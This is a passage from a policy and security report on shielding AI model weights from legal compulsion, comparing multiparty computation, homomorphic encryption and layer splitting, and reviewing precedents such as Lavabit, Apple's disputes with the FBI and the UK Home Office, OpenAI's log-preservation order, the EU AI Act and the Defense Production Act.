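| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 2, one GPU each | Local | 16 to 64 tokens | 5.6 to 8.9 s |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2, one GPU each | Local | 16 to 64 tokens | 6.2 to 10.6 s |

The rows are not fully comparable. PUMA hides both the weights and the prompt. Ma and colleagues mainly want to hide the prompt and treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. They write that their method also works with weights held in shares, but their times may not include the extra work this takes. Each pass also used up 69 to 160 GB of keys, which the servers cannot reuse.

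The parties can generate later tokens faster because they keep intermediate results from earlier ones. *MPCache* (2025) describes a way to discard the less useful results, which makes generating these tokens about twice as fast.

Distance between the parties matters more than any of these improvements. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) measured the computation for BERT-Base on their GPUs and estimated the network delays. With function secret sharing, a pass took 1.3 seconds on a fast local network and 33 seconds on a connection with the same bandwidth but a 70-millisecond round trip, roughly the delay between New York and London. An older method that splits numbers into bits went from 5.2 to 182 seconds. The added time is almost entirely waiting, equivalent to about 450 round trips for the first method and 2,500 for the second.

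Huang and colleagues treat the long-distance figures as the realistic ones. MPC protects the weights only if the parties do not pool their shares, which is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or under one provider. The possibility of a legal order gives a developer an even stronger reason to separate the servers, because two companies in the same building are probably subject to the same court.

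### An estimate for the running example

Nobody has published a test of MPC on a trillion-parameter model, so the figures here are estimates. As a baseline, *Cerium* (2025) reports that one B200 GPU running Llama3-8B without protection processes a 128-token prompt in 0.02 seconds.

```
Ordinary     1 GPU  × 0.02 s / 128 tokens  =  0.00016 GPU-seconds per token
On shares    2 GPUs × 10.6 s /  64 tokens  =  0.33 GPU-seconds per token
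Ratio        about 2,100
```

Ma and colleagues used a slower type of GPU, which accounts for part of the ratio, but their times may leave out the time spent hiding the weights. Commercial services also process many users' prompts together, which makes ordinary serving more efficient. MPC gains from this too. Huang and colleagues found that processing 128 inputs at once raised BERT-Base's throughput by 25 to 51 times over the long-distance connection. A gap of about 1,000 times seems a fair guess, though it could be several times larger or smaller. The developer would then need around a million servers to do the work of its 1,000.

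Memory would be a problem even for a single copy. PUMA splits each number into three 64-bit shares and gives each party two of them. A weight that normally takes one byte therefore takes 16 bytes at each party, and the 1 TB model takes 16 TB. Each party would need eleven of the example's servers, for a total of 33.

The round trips between parties would also make users wait. BERT-Base needs 450, or about 38 for each of its 12 layers. If the example's model has 100 layers and needs as many round trips per layer, each token requires about 3,800. With parties in New York and London, users would wait more than four minutes per token, and about a day and a half for a 500-token answer. On a network with a 0.1-millisecond round trip, the wait would be about 0.4 seconds per token.

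More money would buy more servers, but it wouldn't shorten the distance between them. Better protocols could reduce the number of round trips, as function secret sharing already has. For now, MPC might suit a small model, or a few high-value questions that can wait overnight. Protected hardware is far more practical for serving the public. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a throughput loss of under 10 percent in protected CPUs and concluded that such hardware is the only pragmatic way to protect a language model today.

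### Training on shares

Training requires everything that answering does, and more. Because the weights change at every step, the parties can't reveal a masked table once and keep using it. They also have to calculate gradients in shares, and the Adam optimizer needs a square root and a division for every weight at every step.

*Silenzio* (2025) addresses secure training for multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler networks than language models. PUMA's result for inference has no established counterpart for training a large language model on shares.

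A rough calculation suggests why. The two servers of Ma and colleagues take 8.9 seconds to process 64 tokens with LLaMA-7B, or about seven tokens a second. Reading the example's roughly 2.5 trillion training tokens once would take one such pair 11,000 years, and ten thousand pairs a little over a year. This estimate covers only the model's predictions, which are about a third of the arithmetic in training, and LLaMA-7B has less than 1 percent of the example's parameters. Larger batches would speed this up, but probably not enough.

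### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertext without having the key, so the server can work alone and network delays hardly matter. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and the server has to run a computationally heavy procedure called bootstrapping before the noise ruins the result. *Cerium* reports 5,890 bootstraps in one pass through Llama3-8B.

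Recent systems run the same model that Ma and colleagues tested, or one very close to it:

- *Cerium* took 43 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama3-8B on eight B200 GPUs.
- You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, took 21.6 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s.
- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers on one H100 and released their code.

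These times cover reading the prompt, and generating each further token of the answer takes more work. *Cachemir* (2026) deals with generating these tokens and tests models of up to eight billion parameters.

None of this hides the weights from the company running the model. In the usual arrangement, according to Huang and colleagues, the user encrypts the prompt with their own key, and the weights stay in plaintext on the server. A government could copy them from there.

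The developer could encrypt the weights as well, but this would take much more storage and computation. With the settings in *Cachemir*, one ciphertext takes up about 29 MB and holds at most 32,768 numbers, or about 880 bytes per number. The example's 1 TB model would grow to as much as 880 TB, although smaller settings for the weights would reduce this. Computation would also be slower, because current systems mostly multiply a ciphertext by an unencrypted number, which is faster than multiplying two ciphertexts.

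Someone would still need a key to decrypt the answers, and the same key would decrypt the weights. If the developer holds the key, it can be ordered to hand it over. If several organisations each hold part of the key, they can decrypt answers together and refuse to decrypt the weights. The server would then hold no readable weights, but the developer would again depend on the organisations not to combine their parts to decrypt them.

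### Giving each party different layers

A much faster way to divide a model is by layers. In the running example, five companies could each run 20 of the 100 layers, with each company passing its results to the next. The companies do ordinary arithmetic at ordinary speed. If each handover takes 35 milliseconds, the handovers add about 0.2 seconds per token, compared with more than four minutes for MPC over the same distance. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites a volunteer network called Petals that reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

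However, each company can read its own layers, so an order to one company yields 200 GB of real weights. Orders to four companies yield 80 percent of the model, and a government with enough chips could try to train the missing layers itself. If the second and fourth companies cooperate, they have all the inputs and outputs of the third company's layers. Solving for the weights of 20 consecutive layers is much harder than for a single layer, but these records would be good data for training a substitute.

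Petals has nothing to stop participants from collecting all the layers over time, by leaving and rejoining in different positions. Long and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps changing the layers so that copies from different times do not fit together. A simplified version uses two companies that each hold one weight:

```
                            Company 1    Company 2    Product
At the start                    6            4           24
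After a random factor of 3     18           4/3          24
After a random factor of 2     36           2/3          24
```

The model's output stays the same. But someone who copied 18 from the first company on Monday and 2/3 from the second on Tuesday would get 12, which is wrong. Real models use large random tables instead of single factors, and the companies delete each table after applying it.

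The changes add little overhead. Long and colleagues found that a change every 30 seconds made answers take about 3 percent longer. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6 percent. They trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, and the quality was practically the same as without the changes. When they combined layers of a one-billion-parameter model from different times, repairing the combined model took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train it from scratch. All the tests were simulations on a single machine, so the overhead could be higher over a real network.

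The design is meant to stop volunteers from stealing the model, and it assumes that most of them are honest. It would work less well against a government that can give orders to all the companies. The layers fit together at any one moment, so the government could order each company to save a copy of its part at noon on Monday. It could also order the companies to keep the random tables instead of deleting them, then use the tables to convert an old copy of one part to match a newer copy of another.

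### How many orders would be enough

MPC security proofs assume a limit on how many parties collude. An honest-majority protocol is secure as long as fewer than half of them do. A dishonest-majority protocol can tolerate collusion by all but one party, but it usually requires more computation and communication. When the threat is a legal demand, every party that governments can compel counts as colluding.

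PUMA splits the weights among three parties and assumes that a majority of them are honest. Each party holds two of the three shares of every weight, so any two parties together hold all three shares. If the parties are companies and two of them are American, the US government would need only those two to obtain the weights.

In two-server systems such as FuseFSS, neither server can reveal anything on its own, but someone has to prepare the triples and keys. In the worked example, the dealer who prepares them knows that a = 5, and both parties learn that w − a = 1. A dealer who kept a record of a would need only one party's cooperation to find that the weight is 6. The dealer should delete its records at once, but an order to preserve data could forbid that. The two servers can instead produce the triples together without a dealer, which takes more computing and communication.

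| Arrangement | Who must comply for the government to get the whole model | What one order yields |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties, as in PUMA | Any two | Nothing readable |
| Two servers and a dealer | Both servers, or one server and a dealer that kept its records | Nothing readable |
| Eleven parties, honest majority | Any six | Nothing readable |
| Five parties, dishonest majority | All five | Nothing readable |
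| Five parties with different layers | All five | A fifth of the weights |

Splitting the weights among more parties makes them harder to obtain. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests private inference with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties. Its protocols use packed secret sharing, which puts several secrets into one set of shares. This saves work, but in general it also lowers the number of colluding parties the system can withstand, so an auditor should ask for that exact number. As with key custody, using 63 companies in one country adds little protection against that country's government.

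PUMA and FuseFSS also assume that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A company under a legal order might not follow the protocol. In the worked example, party 1 could add 1 to its final share, changing the result from 24 to 25 without party 2 noticing. In some protocols, a cheating party can use such errors to learn the other side's secrets. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a system that also protects against cheating parties, and describe extending their own method to stronger attackers as future work. Protection from compelled parties requires a protocol that withstands cheating, which would probably run slower than the speeds in the table of measured systems.

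As with protected hardware, someone other than the developer would also have to review each software update, because an update could make the parties reveal their shares.

### Who had the model before the split

In PUMA, a model owner starts with the whole model and gives shares of it to the three parties. The shares protect the weights from those parties, but the owner still has the original. The developer would have to delete every earlier copy before an order arrived, as it would when moving finished weights into protected hardware.

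Training on shares from the beginning would avoid this problem, but it isn't practical at this scale. Dividing the model by layers from the beginning is practical, and it is the main strength of the design by Long and colleagues, because no participant ever has the full set of weights, during training or afterwards. This holds only if the participants are independent of each other, since a developer that runs all five parts in its own data centers has the whole model.

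Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can then inspect the weights or switch the model off, which prevents some safety tests and could help people who want to run a harmful service. Ma and colleagues warn that MPC also makes misuse harder to detect, because it hides prompts from the provider. They suggest setting limits on each user and checking answers when the system reveals them.

A developer could also combine MPC with protected hardware. It would train the model inside a TEE, which would split the finished weights and send one share to each party without releasing a readable copy. The chip vendor's keys and the physical security of the machines would matter only until the split. Afterwards, someone who broke into one party's servers would get only that party's share. Fine-tuning on shares is too slow, so to make the next version of the model, the parties would have to send their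 shares back into a TEE. Whoever approves the program running there could again decide who gets the weights.

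## What firms have been ordered to surrender, build or keep

A court or a minister may order a developer to undo any division of its keys or weights. The best evidence of how far such orders can go comes from disputes over email, a locked phone, cloud backups and chat logs, so applying it to model weights takes some inference. Much depends on whether the company can already comply when the order arrives, can comply only after writing new software, or gave up the ability before anyone asked.

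### Lavabit and its private keys

Lavabit was a small email company in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. It offered to encrypt customers' stored mail under their own passwords, so that the company could not read it. But its servers also held the private keys for the encrypted connections customers used to log in. Anyone who had those keys and could watch the traffic could read every customer's password and messages as they passed.

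In June 2013, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Lavabit to let the FBI install a pen register for one account. A pen register records who communicates with whom and when, but not what they write. The law behind the order requires a provider to give any technical help needed to install the device. Because Lavabit encrypted its connections, the device would have been useless without the keys.

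Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, refused to hand over the keys. He offered to collect the data on the one account himself for $2,000, but prosecutors rejected this and obtained a search warrant for the keys. On 1 August, a district judge ordered him to produce them. Levison delivered an 11-page printout in 4-point type, from which the FBI would have had to copy 2,560 characters by hand. The judge held Lavabit in contempt and fined it $5,000 a day until it provided a usable electronic copy. Levison complied two days later and closed the company on 8 August.

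A federal appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014. Lavabit argued that the pen register law did not extend to its private keys, but the judges left that question open because Lavabit had not raised it in the lower court. Levison, who had attended an early hearing without a lawyer, had told the district judge only that handing over the keys would compromise his whole network.

A developer that encrypts its model file and keeps the key is in Lavabit's position and can immediately comply with an order to surrender the key. Printing the key, as Levison did, would not cause a delay, because a 32-byte key is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal.

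The developer would also lack Lavabit's best objection, which was that the keys exposed 400,000 people so that the FBI could watch one. The key to the weights exposes only the weights, which belong to the company that received the order. A developer could argue instead that a government copy might leak and cause severe harm. It should raise that and every other argument it has at the first hearing.

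### Apple, the FBI and software that did not exist

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone made users wait between wrong passcode guesses and might erase its data after the tenth.

On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. She suggested that Apple write and sign a version of its operating system that would work only on that phone, remove its two limits on passcode guesses, and let a computer enter the guesses. The FBI could not do this itself because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

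The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977, the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help install pen registers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it and whether the government needed its help. Apple replied that writing new software to defeat its own security went far beyond the help ordered in 1977.

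On 29 February, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered what help communications companies must give and had never required this kind, so a court could not use the All Writs Act to require it. His ruling did not depend on Apple's technical ability. The New York phone ran an older system, and Apple could extract data from it with tools it already had, whereas the other judge had ordered Apple to build something new.

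Neither case reached an appeals court. The day before the California hearing, the government asked to postpone it, and a week later it said an outside party had helped it get into the phone. In April, it dropped the New York case after someone supplied the passcode.

The equivalent order for weights would require the developer to write and approve a program that exports them from its protected servers. The developer would find it harder than Apple did to argue that the work was too burdensome, because a small change to its existing serving program would be enough. If an outside reviewer also had to approve the program, prosecutors could seek an order against the reviewer too, since the telephone company ordered to help in 1977 had not been accused of anything either. A reviewer abroad would be much harder to compel.

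The All Writs Act only helps a court carry out a power it already has, such as enforcing a search warrant, so prosecutors would first need a legal basis for demanding a particular model's weights. Other statutes may supply one, and the Defense Production Act has already come up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### A British order to keep a capability

Britain has a law for the situation the FBI faced, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. It lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to have and keep the means to carry out surveillance warrants. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is an independent senior judge, must approve it. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" that it, or someone acting on its behalf,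 has applied to communications or data.

Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups and can produce the backups in response to a warrant. It cannot do this for customers who use Advanced Data Protection, because only their own devices hold the keys. The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, about two years after Apple began offering the feature in Britain.

The notice is still secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, planned to work from "assumed facts", hypothetical facts agreed so that the lawyers could argue in public. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, these described an obligation "to provide and maintain a capability to disclose categories of data" in a cloud backup service. The assumed obligation covered users worldwide and iCloud data in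 general, not just data under Advanced Data Protection.

In February 2025, Apple withdrew its end-to-end encrypted backup feature in Britain. It could stop new users from turning the feature on, but it could not decrypt existing users' backups until they turned it off themselves. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that Apple gave these users time to do so.

The Record infers that by withdrawing the feature, Apple "effectively complied". If the assumed facts are accurate, that is at most partly right for the January notice, because Apple kept offering the feature in every other country. In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* cites a Financial Times report that the Home Office issued a new notice in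 September, limited to British users. The Record's inference fits that notice better. Computer Weekly adds that Apple may have trouble telling who counts as British, for example when a British citizen lives in the United States.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge to the first notice in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* quotes a "change in circumstances" as the reason and says both sides agreed to end the case. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

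On 19 November 2026, the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Until then the notice stands, and TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that British customers still cannot use Advanced Data Protection.

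*UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two of Apple's five grounds for challenging the order. One is that the power may not extend to interception outside Britain, and the other is that the government may not use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The second matters more for model weights because, if Apple wins on it, a developer could argue that the power does not let ministers decide how it secures its own model.

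Computer Weekly reports that the government is expected to argue that the notice preserves access it had before Apple introduced stronger encryption. A developer that locked itself out of weights it could once read would face the same argument.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much access a notice gives. FIPR, a British foundation for research on information policy, says it permits "bulk access" to everyone's data. Computer Weekly, analysing the assumed facts, says investigators would still need warrants for particular people, premises or operations. Both are partly right, because the company must be able to decrypt any account, but the warrants limit which accounts the authorities may ask for. More importantly, FIPR argues that once a company keeps this ability, its staff become the weakest point in its security, and any government can send them an order.

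### Whether the British Act reaches a model developer

The Act's definition of a telecommunications service includes services that help people create, manage or store messages sent over a network. A chatbot that receives prompts over the Internet and stores the conversations probably qualifies if it has users in Britain, wherever its developer is based. A laboratory that trains a model but has no users would be harder to include, although a notice can also go to a company that proposes to become an operator.

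The law applies straightforwardly to users' conversations. An interception warrant can cover them, and a notice could require the developer to keep the ability to decrypt them. Such a notice would directly threaten designs in which a user's device encrypts a prompt for a protected program and the developer never sees it. The developer might have to withdraw that feature in Britain, as Apple did.

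A notice can also support equipment interference warrants, which let the authorities obtain information from computers, including information that is not a communication. Such a warrant could therefore cover a file of weights on a server, even though weights are neither messages nor records of who sent them, and a notice could require the developer to remain able to decrypt the file. This reading of the Act is possible but not established.

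An American developer would have some protection even on this reading. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets British courts enforce a notice against a company abroad if the notice relates to interception or communications data, but not if it relates only to equipment interference. The Home Office could therefore go to court to enforce a notice about users' conversations, but probably not one that concerned only weights. A developer based in Britain would not have this protection.

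It would also be within reach of national security notices, which come under the same part of the Act as these rules, *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*. These notices can require an operator in Britain to take whatever steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security, including providing services to help an intelligence agency. Providing the use of a model fits this wording more naturally than handing over its weights. Ministers cannot use the notices mainly to get something that requires a warrant.

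Someone who designs a system to resist a notice should also note four details of the Act:

- The phrase "by or on behalf of that operator" covers protection that the developer applied to its own weights. It probably also covers encryption by outside key holders whom the developer hired.
- The Home Secretary must consider technical feasibility and cost before giving a notice. But the government must also contribute something to the operator's costs, which weakens an objection based on expense.
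- If the operator asks for a review, it does not have to comply until the review is over. In the meantime it must not make any change that would reduce its ability to help with warrants.
- A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds to it.

The rule about reviews could stop a developer from deleting extra copies of its weights just before it planned to. Suppose the developer in the running example has moved its finished weights into protected hardware and plans to wipe the other copies on Friday. On Wednesday it receives a notice covering those systems and asks for a review. It does not have to hand over anything yet, but it can no longer wipe the copies.

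Apple's experience also suggests that a developer cannot rely on having given up access years earlier to protect it from a notice. Apple could not decrypt the protected backups when the notice arrived, but the notice still applied to its service. A developer that had destroyed the administrator cards for its key service, as Apple did for iCloud Keychain, might be unable to unlock its existing model, but a notice could still require it to build the next one differently.

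Apple can cite a European case about the messaging service Telegram, mentioned by Computer Weekly, which implied that systematically weakening encryption interferes disproportionately with people's right to privacy. An AI developer probably could not use the same argument against an order for model weights, because such an order does not expose anyone's private messages.

### OpenAI's deleted conversations

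In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The New York Times and other publishers, rather than a government, had asked for the order. They were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that it was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

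OpenAI objected that this would break its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and the court later ordered it to hand over the 20 million chats mentioned earlier.

The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention. OpenAI did not store their conversations, and the court had not told it to start. A promise to delete data later was therefore much weaker protection than not storing it.

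Developers always store their weights, at least while they train and improve a model. A similar order could require the developer in the running example to keep its twenty checkpoints, its fine-tuned versions, the 2 TB original and the keys to all of them. A copyright owner could seek such an order without any surveillance law by claiming that the weights contained copies of a book. A government could later demand what the lawsuit had preserved. The best defence is to delete unneeded copies on a regular schedule, long before any dispute.

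### Access for European evaluators

Unlike the other laws discussed here, the European Union's AI Act was written to cover AI models. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission may do this to investigate serious risks across the Union, or to check whether the developer complies with the Act when the documents the Commission has received are not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

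A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2026.

The article does not mention weights, and most tests do not require them. For studies of a model's internals, the Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include access to the weights. The developer could probably respond by letting the evaluators run their programs on its own protected machines.

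A well-designed lock on the weights is therefore compatible with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft. A lock that also kept out evaluators would cause difficulty. If the developer's hardware accepted only one serving program and nobody could approve another, the Commission could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The Act has no general exemption for a developer that made deeper access impossible, though the Commission would have to show why prompts were not enough. A developer could avoid this dispute by having evaluation programs approved before it locks the system.

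### When inability is a defence

The table compares how these laws treat the three positions a developer might be in. Several entries are judgments about unsettled law.

| Power | The developer can comply now | It would have to write software | It gave up the ability earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance order or warrant | It must comply, unless a court accepts its objections | Unsettled, beyond ordinary technical help | Generally a good answer |
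| All Writs Act | Depends on the judge, as in New York | One judge ordered it, but no appeals court ruled | A good answer unless new software could restore the ability |
| UK technical capability notice | It must comply | It must do the work if the notice requires it | The notice can require it to restore the ability |
| Order to preserve evidence | It must stop deleting | It normally need not start new recording | A good answer if the deletion was routine |
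| EU AI Act evaluation | It must give access or risk a fine | It may have to build a way in for evaluators | Uncertain, and a fine is possible |

American law is fairly tolerant of companies that gave up access in advance. A 1994 statute requires telephone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps, but they must decrypt a customer's messages only if they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. No general federal law requires a company to keep a key to its own data. Signal can therefore truthfully answer a subpoena with a few timestamps.

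Being unable to obey a court order is also a defence against civil contempt, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Rylander* (1983) that a person who claims this must produce evidence. A developer that says its weights are "encrypted" would still need to show a judge where they are readable, who can approve programs, and how it recovers from a failure.

A company that destroys a key after an order arrives can be in contempt, and destroying one to obstruct an expected investigation can be a crime. A developer should therefore record when it gave up access and why. A judge would view a dated decision to protect the weights against theft, carried out on schedule, very differently from a wipe in the week that investigators called.

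Most developers today can already comply with an order to hand over their weights. A developer that serves its model on protected hardware but controls the list of approved programs would first have to write a program to export the weights. That might give it an argument against an order under the All Writs Act, but under a British notice it would mainly affect how long the developer had to do the work. Only a developer that needs outsiders to approve such a program, and kept no other copy of the weights, can say that it has given up the ability to export them.

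### What a company may say about an order

When Levison closed Lavabit, he told his customers that the law prevented him from explaining why. Court records became public two months later. The San Bernardino case was public from the start, so Apple could publish a letter to its customers and other companies could support it in court. In the United States, secrecy usually depends on a statute or a judge's order in the case, and the company can ask a court to lift it.

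British law automatically bars a company that receives a technical capability notice, and anyone who works for it, from revealing that the notice exists unless the Home Secretary permits it. The Record notes that the law would have prohibited Apple from saying that a notice was the reason it withdrew Advanced Data Protection. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

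In February 2026, Britain's information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about the notice.

The tribunal's November ruling does not change this for other companies. According to Stanciuc, the judges found that officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice, and remarked that anyone could get the answer by typing the question into Google's chatbot. The government lost because it had not kept the notice secret, so a developer whose notice never leaked could not make the same argument.

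These rules make a public claim of inability less reliable over time. Suppose a developer announces in January that it cannot export its weights, and in June receives a notice requiring it to regain that ability. It could withdraw the claim without giving a reason, as Apple withdrew its feature, or leave the claim on its website after it became false. Customers should treat an unexplained withdrawal as a warning, but a claim that stays in place does not prove that the developer still cannot export its weights.

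Apple says that it has "never built a backdoor or master key to any of our products or services". That can be true even though Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can decrypt them for the police. Similarly, a developer might truthfully say that it has never built a tool to export its weights, even if it could build one in an afternoon. A more useful statement would name the people outside the company whose refusal would stop an export.

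A developer's outside reviewers or key holders may not know that a government is behind a request. Under the British rule, the developer would need permission to tell them about a notice. The developer might send them a new program described as routine maintenance, and the reviewers would have to find the export function without any warning.

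## Orders to run the model instead of handing it over

Every design so far tries to stop the weights from leaving the developer's control. But a government that wants a model to translate intercepted calls or find flaws in software needs only the model's answers. Suppose the developer in the running example cannot export its weights unless three foreign organisations agree. It could still comply at once with an order to run the model on the government's questions, because those organisations have already approved the program it uses to serve the model.

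In compelled operation, a legal order requires the developer to run, adapt or retrain the model while keeping the weights. In the United States, the Defense Production Act is the law most likely to support such an order. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

### Four ways to demand use

The mildest demand is for priority service. The government buys the ordinary product but goes ahead of other customers. If the developer had 1,000 servers and the government needed 100 of them, everyone else would share the other 900. The model and the terms of use would not change.

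A government could also demand service without usage restrictions, which would require the developer to give up its contractual right to forbid certain purposes. If the contract had forbidden mass surveillance, the model would now help with it immediately unless the developer had also trained it to refuse such work.

Retraining could remove those refusals or teach the model a new task, but the government would have to return to the developer for each further change. Once the retrained version existed, a later order for the weights could cover it too.

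Finally, the government could demand a copy of the model that runs on government systems. If government administrators can read those machines' memory, the developer has in effect handed over the weights. If the copy runs in protected hardware that releases only answers, the government can use the model without a connection to the developer but cannot read the weights.

| Can the government... | Priority service | Unrestricted service | Retraining | Protected copy on its systems | Readable weights |
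|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use the model for any purpose? | No | Unless the model refuses | For the purposes it ordered | Unless the software or model refuses | Yes, after removing refusals |
| hide its prompts from the developer? | Only if the service protects prompts | Only if the service protects prompts | Only if the service protects prompts | Yes | Yes |
| continue if the developer withdraws? | No | No | No | Until it needs the key again | Yes |
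| change the model itself? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| get new versions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer delivers them | No |

For many purposes, a government would find it more useful to have the developer run the model than to hold a copy. With only the 1 TB file, it would need its own servers and engineers, and the model would become outdated. As a customer, it would get help from the developer's staff, use of its spare capacity and each new version. Having a copy matters most when the government wants to hide what it is doing, expects the developer to refuse, or needs the model to work when outside networks are down.

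### Learning a model from its answers

A government could also use the answers to train its own model. In distillation, engineers send many prompts to one model, the teacher, and train a second model, the student, on the answers. The student can start as a pretrained model whose weights are public, so the engineers do not have to repeat the teacher's pretraining.

The answers take up far less space than the weights. Suppose each of the developer's servers generates 5,000 tokens a second for all its users together:

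```
One million answers of 1,000 tokens each  =  10^9 tokens, about 4 GB of text
Time on one server                        =  10^9 / 5,000  =  200,000 s, or 2.3 days
```

RAND's suggested output cap of 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model would allow twelve such collections a year. Copying the weights under that cap would take 20 years, so the cap works well against copying but does little against imitation. With priority on all 1,000 servers, the government could collect 2.5 trillion tokens in about six days, which is as much text as the example's model was trained on.

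A million answers could probably teach a student model a good deal about one narrow job, such as sorting reports by topic, but they would cover a general-purpose model's abilities much more thinly. The student learns only from answers to the questions the engineers think to ask, and a small student may be unable to match the teacher however many answers it is trained on.

The teacher's refusals also limit what a student can learn. If the teacher won't discuss nerve agents, a million prompts about them will produce mostly refusals, so unrestricted service is more useful to an imitator than priority service. Developers' terms of use also commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the answers, and an order that set aside usage restrictions might set aside that one too.

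An order could require the service to provide token probabilities as well as text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but a service usually shows only the token it picks. If the service also reported "Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent", the student model would learn the right answer and the most likely mistake from a single prompt.

The developer can test how much ability a government could copy this way by giving a small team the access an order would provide. The team would spend a month training a student model on the original's outputs, and the developer would then compare the two models on the tasks it most wants to withhold. If the student does nearly as well as the original on a task, securing the weights does not keep that ability from a government that can use the model.

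### What the Defense Production Act can require

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, February 2026) analyses how it might apply to an AI developer. The Biden administration had already used the Act's information-gathering powers, in Title VII, to make developers report on training, safety tests and model weights. The powers to compel supply, in Title I, are much stronger.

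One of these powers lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. A demand for priority access to an AI company's ordinary service would therefore rest on well-established authority.

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions, if he considers this necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. These broader powers are largely untested. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented how rarely presidents have used allocation since the 1950s.

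The main dispute over unrestricted service is whether it is the same product Anthropic already sells. The government would probably argue that the weights and abilities are the same and only the contract differs. Anthropic would probably reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted version. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act can make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to state this clearly.

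By default, the regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise in both cases. Rozenshtein concludes that neither side's argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. A developer could respond by citing the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear wording from Congress before accepting that an agency has a sweeping power. The government would still have a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple, because this Act expressly grants a power to compel production. A developer could also argue that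 training choices are expression protected by the First Amendment, but that question is unsettled.

Rozenshtein does not discuss an installed copy, but on his reasoning, whether it counts as a new product should depend on what the developer already sells. A company that licenses its model to banks for use in their own data centers would struggle to call a copy for the Pentagon a new product. A company that has only sold its model's answers over the Internet would have a better argument. Technical design may matter too, because removing a restriction built into every copy requires a new program, while removing a contractual one only requires deleting a clause.

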